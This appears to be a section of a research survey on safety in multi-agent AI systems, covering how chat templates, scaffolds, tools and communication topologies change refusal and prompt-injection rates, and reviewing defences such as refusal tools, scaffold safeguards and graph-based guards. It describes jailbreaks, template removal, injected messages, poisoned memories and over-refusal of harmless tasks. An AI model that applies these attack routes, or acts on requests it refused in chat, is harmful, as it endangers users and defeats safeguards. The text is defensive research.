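A test for hidden traits would need the families to write the defender's example replies instead of the incoming messages. Subliminal learning predicts that traits would then pass mainly to defenders from the same family as the model that wrote the replies, and would appear whichever family writes the test messages.

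No published experiment of this kind appears to use safety data for messages between agents. Lee and colleagues' swap is similar but concerns answers rather than such messages, and CoER's tests with attackers from two model families also changed the tasks. Compute is not a serious obstacle. Three training sets, two defenders and three repeats make 18 runs, or 432 GPU-hours if each run takes the 24 GPU-hours that Pahwa and colleagues needed to train attackers and guards together against jailbreaks.

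## Message formats, role tokens and scaffolds

The scaffold determines where a message appears in the prompt, so a message can be new to a defender even when its author and wording are familiar. Defenders usually train against attacks in only one position. For example, Self-RedTeam's attacker writes the user's turn, while CODEL's attacker hides text in tool results.

### One sentence in three layouts

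A chat template is the fixed layout that turns a conversation into one sequence of tokens. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, write a prompt with a single message as

x = b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ m ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂

where ⊕ joins pieces of text, b opens a turn, m is the message and e closes the turn. The role tokens r₁ and r₂ mark who is speaking, here the user and then the model. Because the prompt ends just after the model's own turn has opened, the model continues with a reply. Templates differ between model families.

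Suppose that a timetable agent sends a booking agent the sentence "The train now leaves at 14:10, so please change the booking." The booking agent's scaffold could deliver it in several ways:

| Layout | What the booking agent's input contains |
|---|---|
| User turn | A marker that opens the user's turn, the sentence, and a marker that closes the turn |
| Tool result | The booking agent's earlier call to the timetable agent, a marker that opens a tool result, the sentence (perhaps as one field of a data record), and a closing marker |
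| Labelled text | A marker that opens the user's turn, the user's original request, the words "Message from the timetable agent", the sentence, and a closing marker |

A timetable agent's message to a booking agent could be laid out in three ways. In the user turn, nothing distinguishes the timetable agent from the person the booking agent works for. As a tool result, the message has its own role token, and the model may treat it as information rather than as an instruction. In the third layout, a label names the sender, but the label is ordinary text that any other sender could also write. A defender's failure rate F(p, m, t) could therefore differ between the three layouts even if the partner p and the topology t stay the same.

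### How refusal can depend on the template

Before instruction tuning, a language model simply continues the text it receives. Instruction tuning then uses conversations in the chat template, and the refusals in that data always come right after the token that opens the model's turn. The model may learn to refuse in that position without learning to refuse everywhere. Without the markers, a harmful request looks more like the start of a document, which the model might just continue. (Subliminal learning can depend on familiar tokens too.)

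Jiang and colleagues used 520 harmful instructions to test this on models from 2023 and 2024. The table shows the percentage of answers that the safety classifier Llama Guard 2 labeled harmful.

| Model | Own template | No template | ChatML template | Vicuna template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3.7 | 40.4 | 37.9 | – |
| Mistral-7B | 22.9 | 55.6 | 9.0 | 4.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0 | 12.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
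| Llama-3-8B | 0.0 | 50.0 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3 | 76.9 | – | 77.7 |

Every model complied more often without a template. Using another family's template had much less effect on the two Llama models and made Mistral-7B safer, so these three models seem to need some recognisable turn structure but not their own exact tokens. Vicuna and GPT-3.5 did about as badly with another family's template as with none.

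A partner in a multi-agent system normally supplies only the message m, and the scaffold adds the template. Some commercial services also prevent customers from changing the template, so Jiang and colleagues could not run this test on Gemini or Claude. A developer could still accidentally weaken an open model's refusals by serving it with the wrong template. More often, the scaffold leaves the template intact and changes the tools, the instructions or the way it divides the work, as in several studies from 2026.

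### Refusing in words and acting through tools

A model that declines a request in conversation may still carry it out when it has a tool. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested this with 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. The prompts come in groups of three with the same intent: a plain chat request, a request to a model with tools, and a request with tools that also pressures the model to comply. The intent is harmful in half of the groups.

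Twenty fixed rules define which tool calls are unsafe, such as those that ask for protected patient data or leave out a required approval. The rules flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs. Among the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, the main measure is the percentage that led to an unsafe call when the model had tools.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after chat refusal | Same, under pressure |
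|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3 | 51.9 | 65.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5 | 28.7 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0 | 22.9 | 22.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3 | 13.2 | 10.7 |
| Command R 7B | 66.7 | 9.8 | 9.8 |

Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen was more than twice as likely to act on a request it had refused. A refusal in chat was also a poor predictor of safe action for Qwen. Its overall rate of unsafe calls was 54.4%, which implies a rate of about 62% for requests it had not refused, only ten points higher than for requests it had refused.

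Command R looks safest partly because it seldom uses tools. It called a tool for 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. Safety reminders in the system prompt helped all five models, some more than others. Compared with a neutral system prompt, they cut the rate of unsafe calls after a chat refusal from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. They took each model's average internal activation on harmful chat prompts, μ_harmful, and on harmless ones, μ_harmless, and calculated the direction between them:

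r = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

The refusal signal for a new prompt is how far its activation extends along r. In four of the five models, all but Llama, the signal was weaker when the prompt involved tools. In all five, a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. The AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case has a weaker signal than a randomly chosen safe one, ranged from 0.76 to 0.86.

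Gupta and colleagues tested whether the weak signal caused the unsafe calls by resetting it to its value on the matching chat prompt. This prevented 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma, mostly because the models stopped using tools. When the models still made a call, it was unsafe 80% to 96% of the time.

The name "refusal signal" may also be inaccurate for the direction r. Removing r altogether made Qwen and Gemma refuse more harmful chat requests, whereas removing a true refusal signal should make them refuse fewer. The direction may partly represent some other difference between harmful and harmless prompts.

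It is also uncertain how much of the behaviour comes from the tools themselves. The chat prompts never mention tools, while the other prompts name specific ones, so the wording changed along with the setting. A comparison with identical wording would separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the wording.

### When the scaffold garbles the question

A scaffold can also lower a safety score without making the model more prone to cause harm. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on up to 2,617 questions each, both directly and through three scaffolds, and analyzed 60,112 answers.

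The ReAct scaffold lets the model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools such as a calculator. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's draft, and the first copy may then revise it. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, gives each part to a separate worker and combines the answers in a final call. The same model plays every role. The table shows the percentage of answers that count as safe or truthful.

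| Test | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four benchmarks | 75.9 | 75.1 | 75.0 | 68.6 |
| TruthfulQA (true answers rather than popular misconceptions) | 83.5 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 64.2 |
| Sycophancy (not giving in to the user's opinion) | 33.8 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 34.2 |

ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold had almost no effect on the overall average, but map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points and truthfulness by 19.3.

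TruthfulQA is a multiple-choice test, but map-reduce tends to drop the answer options from the workers' prompts. Gringras recorded 150 runs, half of which started with answer options in the question. Only eight of the 423 worker prompts that followed contained any options. The workers therefore usually answered an open question, and the final call, which did receive the options, had to match their answers to one of them.

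To measure the effect, Gringras put the options back into every worker's prompt and tested five models on 200 questions about truthfulness and social bias. The table gives the number of safe or correct answers.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
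| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

The five models together lost 173 answers under map-reduce and regained 103 of them, about 60%, when the answer options were restored. Garbled questions therefore probably explain most of the loss on these two benchmarks, though Llama 4 regained nothing. The rest could come from missing context or a real change in behaviour. Restoring the options also changed the workers' prompts in other ways.

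Two smaller tests support the same conclusion. Asking five models to reason at length with the options in place changed their scores by −0.4 to +5.5 points, so longer reasoning alone does not cause the loss. On 50 bias questions, DeepSeek lost 28 points with Gringras's map-reduce but only 4 with a version from LangChain, a popular software framework. In the LangChain version, the workers also receive the original question.

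Missing options cannot explain the changes on one of the four benchmarks, which combines XSTest and OR-Bench and asks for free-form answers to harmful and harmless requests. Map-reduce lowered Llama 4's refusal rate for unsafe requests from 94.4% to 83.2%. This looks like a real loss of safety, perhaps because a harmful request seems more innocent once the scaffold has split it up. For GPT-5.2, the same scaffold lowered the refusal rate for harmless requests from 57.1% to 37.1%.

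The instructions inside a scaffold also affect accuracy. On bias questions whose answer is stated in the accompanying passage, the multi-agent scaffold lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9%. In a separate experiment, Gringras kept the number of calls constant and varied how strongly the instructions warned of bias. Mild instructions changed accuracy by less than 4 points, while the strongest lowered it by 2.3 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral. The strongly warned models more often answered that the passage did not contain the answer, even when it did.

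Averages also hide opposite effects on different models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the overall score by only 0.4 points, but Opus lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8. A developer who changes the scaffold would have to retest the model they use.

### The same model inside a science agent

Gringras used general-purpose scaffolds and few harmful requests. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, with and without each of five scaffolds built for chemistry and biology. A direct request counted as a successful attack if at least one of three answers was harmful. They also used the adaptive attack PAIR. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

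| Scaffold | GPT-5.2, direct | GPT-5.2, PAIR | GPT-5.5, PAIR | GPT-6-Luna, PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 56 | 2 | 2 |
| CACTUS | 4 | 36 | 60 | 24 |
| ChemToolAgent | 20 | 76 | 60 | 26 |
| Biomni | 24 | 76 | 56 | 28 |
| STELLA | 2 | 62 | 54 | 30 |
| DrugAgent | 72 | 58 | 38 | 8 |

The largest increase is 70 points, for DrugAgent with GPT-5.2 on direct requests, which use no disguise or clever wording. DrugAgent had no effect on GPT-6-Luna's answers to direct requests. STELLA made no difference to direct requests with GPT-5.2 but raised PAIR's success against GPT-5.5 from 2% to 54%, which a test using only direct requests would have missed.

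Lee and colleagues don't know which part of a scaffold is responsible. Instructions, extra context, tools and repeated calls could all contribute. Some of the increase may also come from greater ability rather than greater willingness, because a scaffold that makes a model better at chemistry could turn a useless answer into a harmful one. On 50 difficult science questions, GPT-5.2 scored 62% alone and 70% with Biomni, a difference of four questions. That seems too small to explain changes as large as DrugAgent's.

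With 50 requests, each one shifts the success rate by two percentage points. Lee and colleagues ran PAIR only once per combination, and GPT-5.5 judged all the answers, including its own. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, but these limits are unlikely to explain a rise from one successful request to 36.

### Training on several formats

If a defender's refusals depend on the message format, an obvious remedy is to vary the format in training. Jiang and colleagues tried an early version of this by fine-tuning Vicuna-7B on examples with altered formats. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers and the score on MT-Bench, which measures helpfulness in conversation.

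| Training | No template | ChatML template | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4 | 37.9 | 6.28 |
| 5 passes through the data | 2.6 | 33.3 | 6.15 |
| 20 passes through the data | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.02 |

After five training passes, the model was safe without a template but almost as unsafe as before with the ChatML template. Learning to refuse in one altered format evidently did not carry over to another right away. After twenty passes, the model was safe in both cases but somewhat less helpful. The training and test examples came from the same collection of altered formats, so the experiment does not show how the model would handle a new one.

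A trainer could randomly deliver each partner message as a user turn, a tool result or labelled text, and reward the same decision in all three formats. Each format would need to include harmless messages as well as attacks. Otherwise the defender could learn, for example, to ignore all tool results, including a partner's report that a train has been rescheduled.

The tool-call results suggest that training should also vary how the defender can respond. A defender that practises only written refusals gets no direct practice in withholding a tool call, so some training tasks should give it tools that could carry out the harmful request. The judge should then check the defender's tool calls as well as its text.

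### Refusal as an action

Another approach makes refusal one of the agent's tools, so that refusing and acting become alternatives in the same format. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, call their version MOSAIC. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It writes a plan.
2. It may write a separate safety check, which considers matters such as possible harm, irreversible effects and suspicious text in a tool result.
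3. It calls an ordinary tool, gives a final answer or calls the refusal tool, which ends the task and records a reason.

Training uses GRPO. The model makes four attempts at each task, and a judge compares every pair and picks the safer and more appropriate one. An attempt earns 1 point for each win and 0.5 for each tie, so its score ranges from 0 to 3. A judge that only labelled attempts "appropriate" or "inappropriate" would often give all four the same label, which would leave GRPO nothing to learn from. The full reward also includes up to 2 points for correct formatting and a penalty for long turns.

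Agarwal and colleagues trained four open models on one benchmark and tested them on others. For GPT-4o and GPT-5, which they could not train, they only added the MOSAIC instructions and the refusal tool. The table shows results on AgentHarm, which pairs harmful tool-using tasks with similar harmless ones. The harm score, from 0 to 1, measures how fully an agent carries out the harmful tasks.

| Model | Harm score | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused |
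|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 0.18 → 0.09 | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, trained | 0.09 → 0.08 | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% |
| Phi-4, trained | 0.06 → 0.09 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, trained | 0.02 → 0.03 | 98% → 98% | 34% → 39% |
| GPT-4o, scaffold only | 0.31 → 0.07 | 0% → 92% | 0% → 19% |
| GPT-5, scaffold only | 0.11 → 0.06 | 0% → 91% | 0% → 24% |

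The scaffold alone changed GPT-4o's behaviour a lot. For GPT-5, the jump in refusals overstates the gain, because its harm score was only 0.11 even when it refused nothing. Both models also began to refuse about a fifth of harmless tasks.

Training made Qwen2.5-7B clearly safer, but it made Phi-4 more useful and less safe. Qwen2.5-7B's harm score ranged from 0.03 to 0.15 across six repeated runs, always below the original 0.18. Phi-4 had refused 43% of harmless tasks before training. As it grew less cautious, the success rate of indirect prompt injection against it rose from 28% to 39%.

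The separate safety check seems to matter as well as the refusal tool. When Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the tool but without the check, it refused 59% of harmful tasks instead of 87%, which is outside the range of the six repeated runs. However, indirect injections succeeded less often without the check (24% compared with 33%).

MOSAIC's gains for Qwen2.5-7B carry over to some extent to the new tasks, tools and attacks in these tests. But the method needs a scaffold that provides the refusal tool and stops when the agent calls it. A customer who connects the trained model to a scaffold without that tool may lose part of the benefit.

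### Safeguards kept in the scaffold

A developer can also put the safeguards in the scaffold without changing the model. The same safeguards could then protect any model that runs in that scaffold, if they work equally well with each.

*SHE* (Qu, Mao et al., 2026) divides the safeguards into four parts: a system prompt, a bank of safety rules, a memory of past failures and a policy on tool use. GPT-5.5 reviews failed runs, attributes each failure to one of these parts and proposes a limited edit. The scaffold keeps the edit only if safety improves and usefulness does not fall. In one case, an agent that was asked to find and download a note-taking app started to install one by itself. The revised rules let it recommend apps but leave the installation to the user.

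Qu and colleagues developed the safeguards with DeepSeek-V3.2 on 15 tasks, each in a normal version and five versions with attacks, and tested them on 185 other tasks. The average attack success rate was 34.6% without a defence, 8.6% with the initial, hand-designed safeguards and 5.5% after 20 rounds of edits. The initial safeguards therefore accounted for 26.0 of the 29.1 percentage points of improvement. The edits contributed more to usefulness, raising the score for completing tasks under attack from 33.5% to 47.6%.

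They then applied the finished safeguards unchanged to Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M2.7, and report that these models were safer than with no defence. This is encouraging, since each model comes from a different developer. The result is weaker evidence that the edits transferred, because the initial safeguards might have produced most of the improvement, as they did on DeepSeek.

In *Enmo Safety*, Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues (2026) found no such transfer in a similar experiment. Their scaffold checks requests for suspicious words, adds safety guidance, marks untrusted text as data and blocks some risky answers. They improved it automatically on Claude Haiku 4.5 and then tried it on GPT-5.3-Codex. The success rate of prompt injections fell from 24.0% to 16.0%, but that of harmful requests rose from 1.3% to 10.7%. Across all attacks, the scaffold fixed 4 cases and made 10 worse, a difference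 that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18).

The likely cause was guidance that discouraged unnecessary refusals. It addressed a problem with Haiku, which refused many harmless tool tasks. But GPT-5.3-Codex had refused no harmless requests in the test, so the guidance could only make it more permissive.

Khan and colleagues revised the scaffold, this time checking each change on both models, and later tested it on six models. The table shows the percentage of attacks that led to unsafe behaviour.

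| Model | No scaffold | Untrusted text marked as data | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| MAI Code 1.1 Flash | 12.9 | 11.6 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 4.9 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 4.0 | 2.7 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 10.2 | 9.8 | 3.6 |

The full scaffold made a statistically significant difference only for MAI Code and Gemma, the two models that were least safe without it. This evidence is modest because Khan and colleagues ran 18 such tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and about one would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

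Marking untrusted text was the most dependable part of the defence. On all six models, it stopped by itself every prompt injection that had succeeded without it, and the remaining unsafe behaviour came from other kinds of attack. The keyword rules flagged 38.7% of attacks in plain text but only 0.4% after simple changes to spelling or characters.

When the scaffold missed an attack, using it could be worse than having no scaffold. If its rules found nothing suspicious, the scaffold sent the model a message reporting this and encouraging it to complete the task. With disguised requests, the share of harmful tool tasks that Haiku 5.5 completed rose from 0% to 16% (4 of 25). Rewording the message removed this effect but also made the models refuse more harmless tool tasks.

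The different results for SHE and Enmo may come partly from their starting points. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed 34.6% of the time without a defence, which left far more room for improvement than the 4% to 13% in Enmo's six-model test. Another possible reason is that Enmo relies heavily on guidance that each model may interpret differently, whereas SHE's tool policy can block a forbidden call whichever model makes it. The tool policy is only part of the explanation, though. When Qu and colleagues restored the initial version of one part at a time, the attack success rate on DeepSeek rose from 5.5% to 7.3% for the tool policy and to 7.7% for the memory.

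Marking text as data is harder to apply to partners than to web pages. A web page seldom has a good reason to give an agent instructions, but a partner often does. A booking agent that treated every partner's message only as information would never change a booking at a partner's request. A tool policy can be more selective. It could let the booking agent act on the timetable agent's request but require the user's approval for any change that costs money.

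## Communication topologies

The topology and the scaffold both affect what a defender reads. A defender trained at the end of a chain has practised on one message per round, often reworded by the agents before it. In a complete network of eight agents, it would receive seven messages per round, each directly from the agent that wrote it.

### What each agent receives

The table counts one-way links among eight agents. Papers define the layouts slightly differently. In this table, messages in the tree and the star travel in both directions.

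| Topology | What an agent receives | Links among eight agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | The message of the agent just before it | 7 |
| Tree | Messages from its parent and its children | 14 |
| Star | Messages from everyone if it is the hub, otherwise only from the hub | 14 |
| Complete | Messages from every other agent | 56 |

Suppose that each hostile message succeeds with probability p. If successes are independent, the chance that at least one of n messages succeeds is

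1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1, the probability is 10% after one exposure, 27% (1 − 0.9³) after three, and 52% after seven, the most an agent could face in one round of the complete network above.

Real messages are seldom independent. Three copies of the same text probably exploit the same weakness, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If each message succeeds 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of three succeeds ranges from 10%, if they always succeed or fail together, to 30%, if no two ever succeed in the same case. The 10% rate may also change with the number of senders, since a claim can look more credible when three agents repeat it. In a chain, the outcome depends more on how often the relays pass messages on. If two relays each pass on a hostile instruction half the time, it reaches the last agent a quarter of the time and succeeds 2.5% of the time.

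Some messages also make an agent safer. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) compared how four models acted with and without a teammate's message. The effect depended on what the acting agent needed to know, and withholding a message sometimes prevented the agent from completing its task safely. The tasks were synthetic and involved a single action each, but the results suggest that the number of links between agents is a poor predictor of risk.

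*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) found that even the ranking of topologies by rate of harmful behaviour changes from one benchmark to another. Agents had the same roles and private memories in each topology. The table shows these rates in per cent ("mesh" is the paper's term for a network in which agents write to each other directly).

| Benchmark | Star | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|
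| BrowserART (web browsing) | 31.0 | 16.0 | 7.0 |
| RedCode-Gen (writing code) | 17.5 | 42.5 | 20.6 |

The browsing result may have occurred because each mesh agent knew the whole goal and could recognise it as harmful, while the specialists in the star received only small, innocent-looking instructions from the hub. If so, more communication would make agents safer when the overall request is harmful, but less safe when the danger comes from a partner's messages.

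### Training a whole team with AdvEvo-MARL

*AdvEvo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained teams of agents to resist attacks while doing their ordinary work. The agents are Qwen2.5 models with 3 or 7 billion parameters, each with its own weights.

Pan and colleagues began training with a warm-up for the attackers. They took 1,000 harmful requests from public datasets and disguised them with known jailbreak methods. A reasoning model then wrote out how to get from each request to its disguised version, and a judge removed vague or contradictory explanations. The attackers learned to imitate the roughly 4,000 remaining examples. Attackers and defenders then trained together by reinforcement learning. The attackers rewrote prompts from this collection, while the defenders tried to solve mathematics problems without producing anything unsafe.

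Apart from a small term for correct formatting, a defender's reward is

R = α·s + β·t

where s is 1 for a safe output and −1 for an unsafe one, and t is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. In the first half of training, α is 1 and β is 0.5. In the second half, the two weights swap to restore the emphasis on the task.

| Output | Reward, first half | Reward, second half |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and correct | 1.5 | 1.5 |
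| Safe but wrong | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Unsafe but correct | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unsafe and wrong | −1.5 | −1.5 |

In the second half, an unsafe output with the right answer gets a higher reward than a safe one with the wrong answer. Pan and colleagues don't test whether this weakens the defence.

The defenders' rewards depend on both their own responses and the system's final output. If they depended only on the final output, an agent that wrote something unsafe would still be rewarded whenever a teammate removed it. The attackers' reward depends only on the final output and is higher when that output is unsafe.

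AdvEvo-MARL calculates an agent's advantage by subtracting a shared baseline, the average reward of the agent's group (attackers or defenders), from the agent's own reward in the same episode. If three defenders earn 1.5, 1.5 and −0.5, the average is 0.83 and their advantages are 0.67, 0.67 and −1.33, so the update discourages the behavior of the defender that failed. Without the shared baseline, training was less stable, and the defenders' replies became about 13% shorter over the last 50 steps.

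All attackers in an episode receive the same reward for the final output, so subtracting their average, as the formula does, cancels that reward and leaves only the formatting term. Attackers trained with the formula as written would therefore learn nothing about attacking. The program may instead average over several episodes, since Pan and colleagues report that defenders trained with learning attackers did better than defenders trained on fixed prompts, with an attack success rate 12% lower under one of three attacks and slightly lower under the other two.

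### Low attack success with high contagion

Pan and colleagues tested three-agent systems in three layouts. In the chain, each agent reads only its predecessor's message. In the tree, two agents exchange messages and a parent summarises the discussion. In the complete network, every agent messages every other agent. The researchers used three attacks: NetSafe gives one agent a malicious personality, AutoInject inserts hostile text into messages between agents, and UserHijack alters the user's instructions.

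The next table shows results for 7B agents under AutoInject on AIME, a set of difficult mathematics problems. The contagion rate is the share of agents that behave unsafely at any point in an episode.

| Topology | ASR, untrained | ASR, trained | Contagion, untrained | Contagion, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 13.33% | 0% | 15.00% | 1.11% |
| Tree | 31.67% | 1.67% | 22.50% | 3.89% |
| Complete | 33.33% | 3.33% | 67.78% | 45.22% |

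In the complete network, almost half of the trained agents behaved unsafely at some point (the contagion rate), but only 3.33% of the final outputs were harmful (the ASR). The rates can differ because unsafe behaviour by an agent doesn't always reach the final output. For example, if one agent repeats a hostile instruction, a second copies it, and a third ignores it and writes a final answer that contains only the solution, the attack fails but two of the three agents count towards contagion. In the untrained tree, the ASR is higher than the contagion rate because one unsafe parent is enough to make the final output harmful.

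ASR barely differs between the layouts. The test has 60 questions, so 1.67% and 3.33% are one and two harmful outputs. Contagion differs far more, at two of 180 agents in the chain and about 81 in the complete network. The number of links probably explains much of this difference. With three agents, the chain has two one-way links, this tree has four and the complete network has six. More links give AutoInject more messages to corrupt and unsafe text more ways to spread.

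Whether contagion matters depends on what the agents can do. A safe final answer may be enough if they only discuss a mathematics problem, but if they can send emails or delete files, an unsafe intermediate step can do damage that the final answer can't undo.

The paper's text does not match its table on these rates. Pan and colleagues write that their models keep contagion below 35% in every setting, but in the table it is higher than that in complete networks for both model sizes and reaches 50.42% for the 3B agents. They also give 65.53% as the highest ASR among the rival defences, but in the table this is the contagion rate of 3B agents that check their own inputs, and that system's ASR is 34.85%.

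AutoInject on AIME is one of seven tests in each layout, so the average of all seven better represents how the 7B systems performed. The inspector is an additional, untrained agent that checks and corrects messages.

| 7B system | Chain: ASR / contagion | Tree: ASR / contagion | Complete: ASR / contagion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 18.5% / 23.1% | 28.4% / 25.8% | 30.8% / 50.3% |
| Untrained, with inspector | 4.8% / 5.0% | 6.3% / 12.7% | 8.6% / 33.0% |
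| AdvEvo-MARL | 2.1% / 4.6% | 2.8% / 7.4% | 6.3% / 27.0% |

Training removed most of the successful attacks in every layout. It removed four-fifths of the contagion in the chain but less than half in the complete network. The inspector was also less effective against contagion in the complete network, so this weakness does not seem specific to this kind of training.

Complete networks sometimes have less contagion than sparser ones, however. Under NetSafe, contagion among the trained 7B agents was 19.14% in the chain, 24.42% in the tree and 2.58% in the complete network. Perhaps the two honest agents corrected each other more easily when they could communicate directly.

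### Whether trained agents transfer to a new topology

Pan and colleagues show that AdvEvo-MARL works in three topologies, with much more contagion in one of them. They do not report training agents in one topology and testing them in another, so their results do not show how a team trained in a chain would perform in a complete network.

An earlier method by the same group, *Evo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to such a test. It trained a chain of three agents that analyse a problem, solve it and verify the answer. In each episode, the program inserted attack text into the responses of a randomly chosen agent and every agent after it. The attacks evolved by mutation and recombination, with the most successful surviving, while the defending agents shared one set of weights and learned by GRPO.

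They then tested the agents in the chain and in a hierarchical layout not used in training. In the hierarchical layout, a vulnerable model that can process images answers first, and then three agents decide in turn whether to agree. The table shows attack success rates before and after training.

| Test | Layout | 1.5B agents | 3B agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | Chain, as in training | 17% → 13% | 43% → 36% |
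| JailBreakV | Hierarchical | 22.56% → 17.35% | 51.74% → 46.46% |
| HarmBench | Hierarchical | 69% → 48% | 76% → 68% |

Some benefit clearly remained in the new layout. But the benchmark, the first agent and the agents' task also changed, so the figures cannot be used to measure how much the new topology reduced protection. The new layout also resembles the old one, because the three agents act in sequence in both. A complete network would be a harder test.

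*Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies systems in which the links between agents are trained. Manipulating only the links raised the average score for harmful compliance from 27.9 to 76.9, even though the agents had ordinary safety training. Retraining the links reduced harmful compliance in all three topologies tested. This is again evidence that a method works in several topologies, but it does not show that a repair made in one carries over to another.

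To test transfer between topologies directly in text-based agents, researchers could train one team in each of the three AdvEvo-MARL layouts and test every team in all three. They should run the test once with the same number of hostile messages per agent in every layout, and once with the same share of hostile messages. Otherwise, switching to a complete network would change the strength of the attack as well as the topology.

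### Guards that read the message graph

Another approach leaves the agents alone and adds a guard that monitors the whole network. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, treat the agents as points in a graph and their messages as links. After each round of messages, the guard does the following:

1. A text-embedding model turns each agent's messages into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
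2. A graph neural network updates each agent's vector using the vectors of the agents that write to it and the messages they sent.
3. A classifier estimates the probability that each agent is compromised.
4. The guard cuts the outgoing links of suspicious agents before the next round.

The network applies the same update rule to every agent, however many neighbours it has, so the guard can run on a system of any size. Wang and colleagues trained it on labelled attacks in systems of eight GPT-4o-mini agents and applied it to larger systems without retraining. Their "attack success rate" is the share of agents that behave maliciously or incorrectly, which is closer to a contagion rate. After three rounds, the guard reduced this share from 25.9% to zero with 20 agents and from 22.8% to 2.2% with 80. The result was weakest with 65 agents, where the share fell from 50.8% to 11.5%.

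The guard also worked in chains, trees, stars and random networks. The training networks already varied, with between 20% and 100% of the possible links, so this change is milder than it may seem. Changing the model caused more problems than changing the topology. The next table shows the share of misbehaving agents, without and with the guard, after three rounds of tool attacks, which plant hostile instructions in tool results.

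| Agents | Chain | Tree | Star | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (used in training) | 36.5% → 3.0% | 47.5% → 4.2% | 40.2% → 3.6% | 26.2% → 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.6% → 60.8% | 70.8% → 58.3% | 70.7% → 49.1% | 65.0% → 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42.7% → 42.7% | 47.4% → 50.9% | 67.9% → 25.0% | 50.0% → 26.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 20.8% → 29.2% | 25.9% → 29.3% | 16.7% → 25.0% | 17.5% → 24.2% |

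For tool attacks, the guard's effectiveness depended much more on the model family than on the topology. With GPT-4o-mini, the guard was effective in all four topologies. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, more agents misbehaved with the guard than without it in every topology. The guard may have cut off the wrong agents, which would have removed honest messages that could have corrected the others. Wang and colleagues describe the guard as generalising across models. The results for prompt injection and poisoned memories support that description, but the results for tool attacks do not.

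### A guard for unknown attacks

G-Safeguard needs labelled examples of compromised agents, so it may miss an attack that its training did not include. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a guard only on normal conversations. The guard represents each agent as a vector built from the agent's own message, its neighbours' messages and the average of all messages. Training adds random noise to some of these vectors to create artificial anomalies, and the guard learns to place them far from the normal ones. In use, the guard gives the highest anomaly scores to the agents that least resemble the rest.

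Miao and colleagues tested both guards on agents with poisoned memories. The table shows how well each guard ranked compromised agents above normal ones, as an AUC in per cent (guessing gives 50).

| Topology | G-Safeguard, trained on the same kind of attack | G-Safeguard, trained on prompt injection | BlindGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 94.67 | 59.56 | 73.33 |
| Tree | 93.78 | 60.44 | 78.67 |
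| Star | 96.44 | 64.00 | 75.56 |
| Random | 95.56 | 60.44 | 78.22 |

G-Safeguard's scores differed by no more than five points across topologies, but fell by more than 30 when the attack was new. BlindGuard did better against the new attack, though worse than a guard that had trained on it. The test was also easier than real use, where an operator would not know how many agents were compromised. Exactly three were compromised each time, and each guard flagged the three most suspicious agents.

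A false alarm is most disruptive when the flagged agent is the hub of a star topology. Miao and colleagues describe a case in which BlindGuard flagged a harmless hub when the attacker was one of the outer agents. Cutting the hub's outgoing links happened to stop the attack, because the outer agents had no other way to reach each other, but it also ended all cooperation. Attack success rate doesn't measure that loss, so by that metric the mistake would count as a successful defence.

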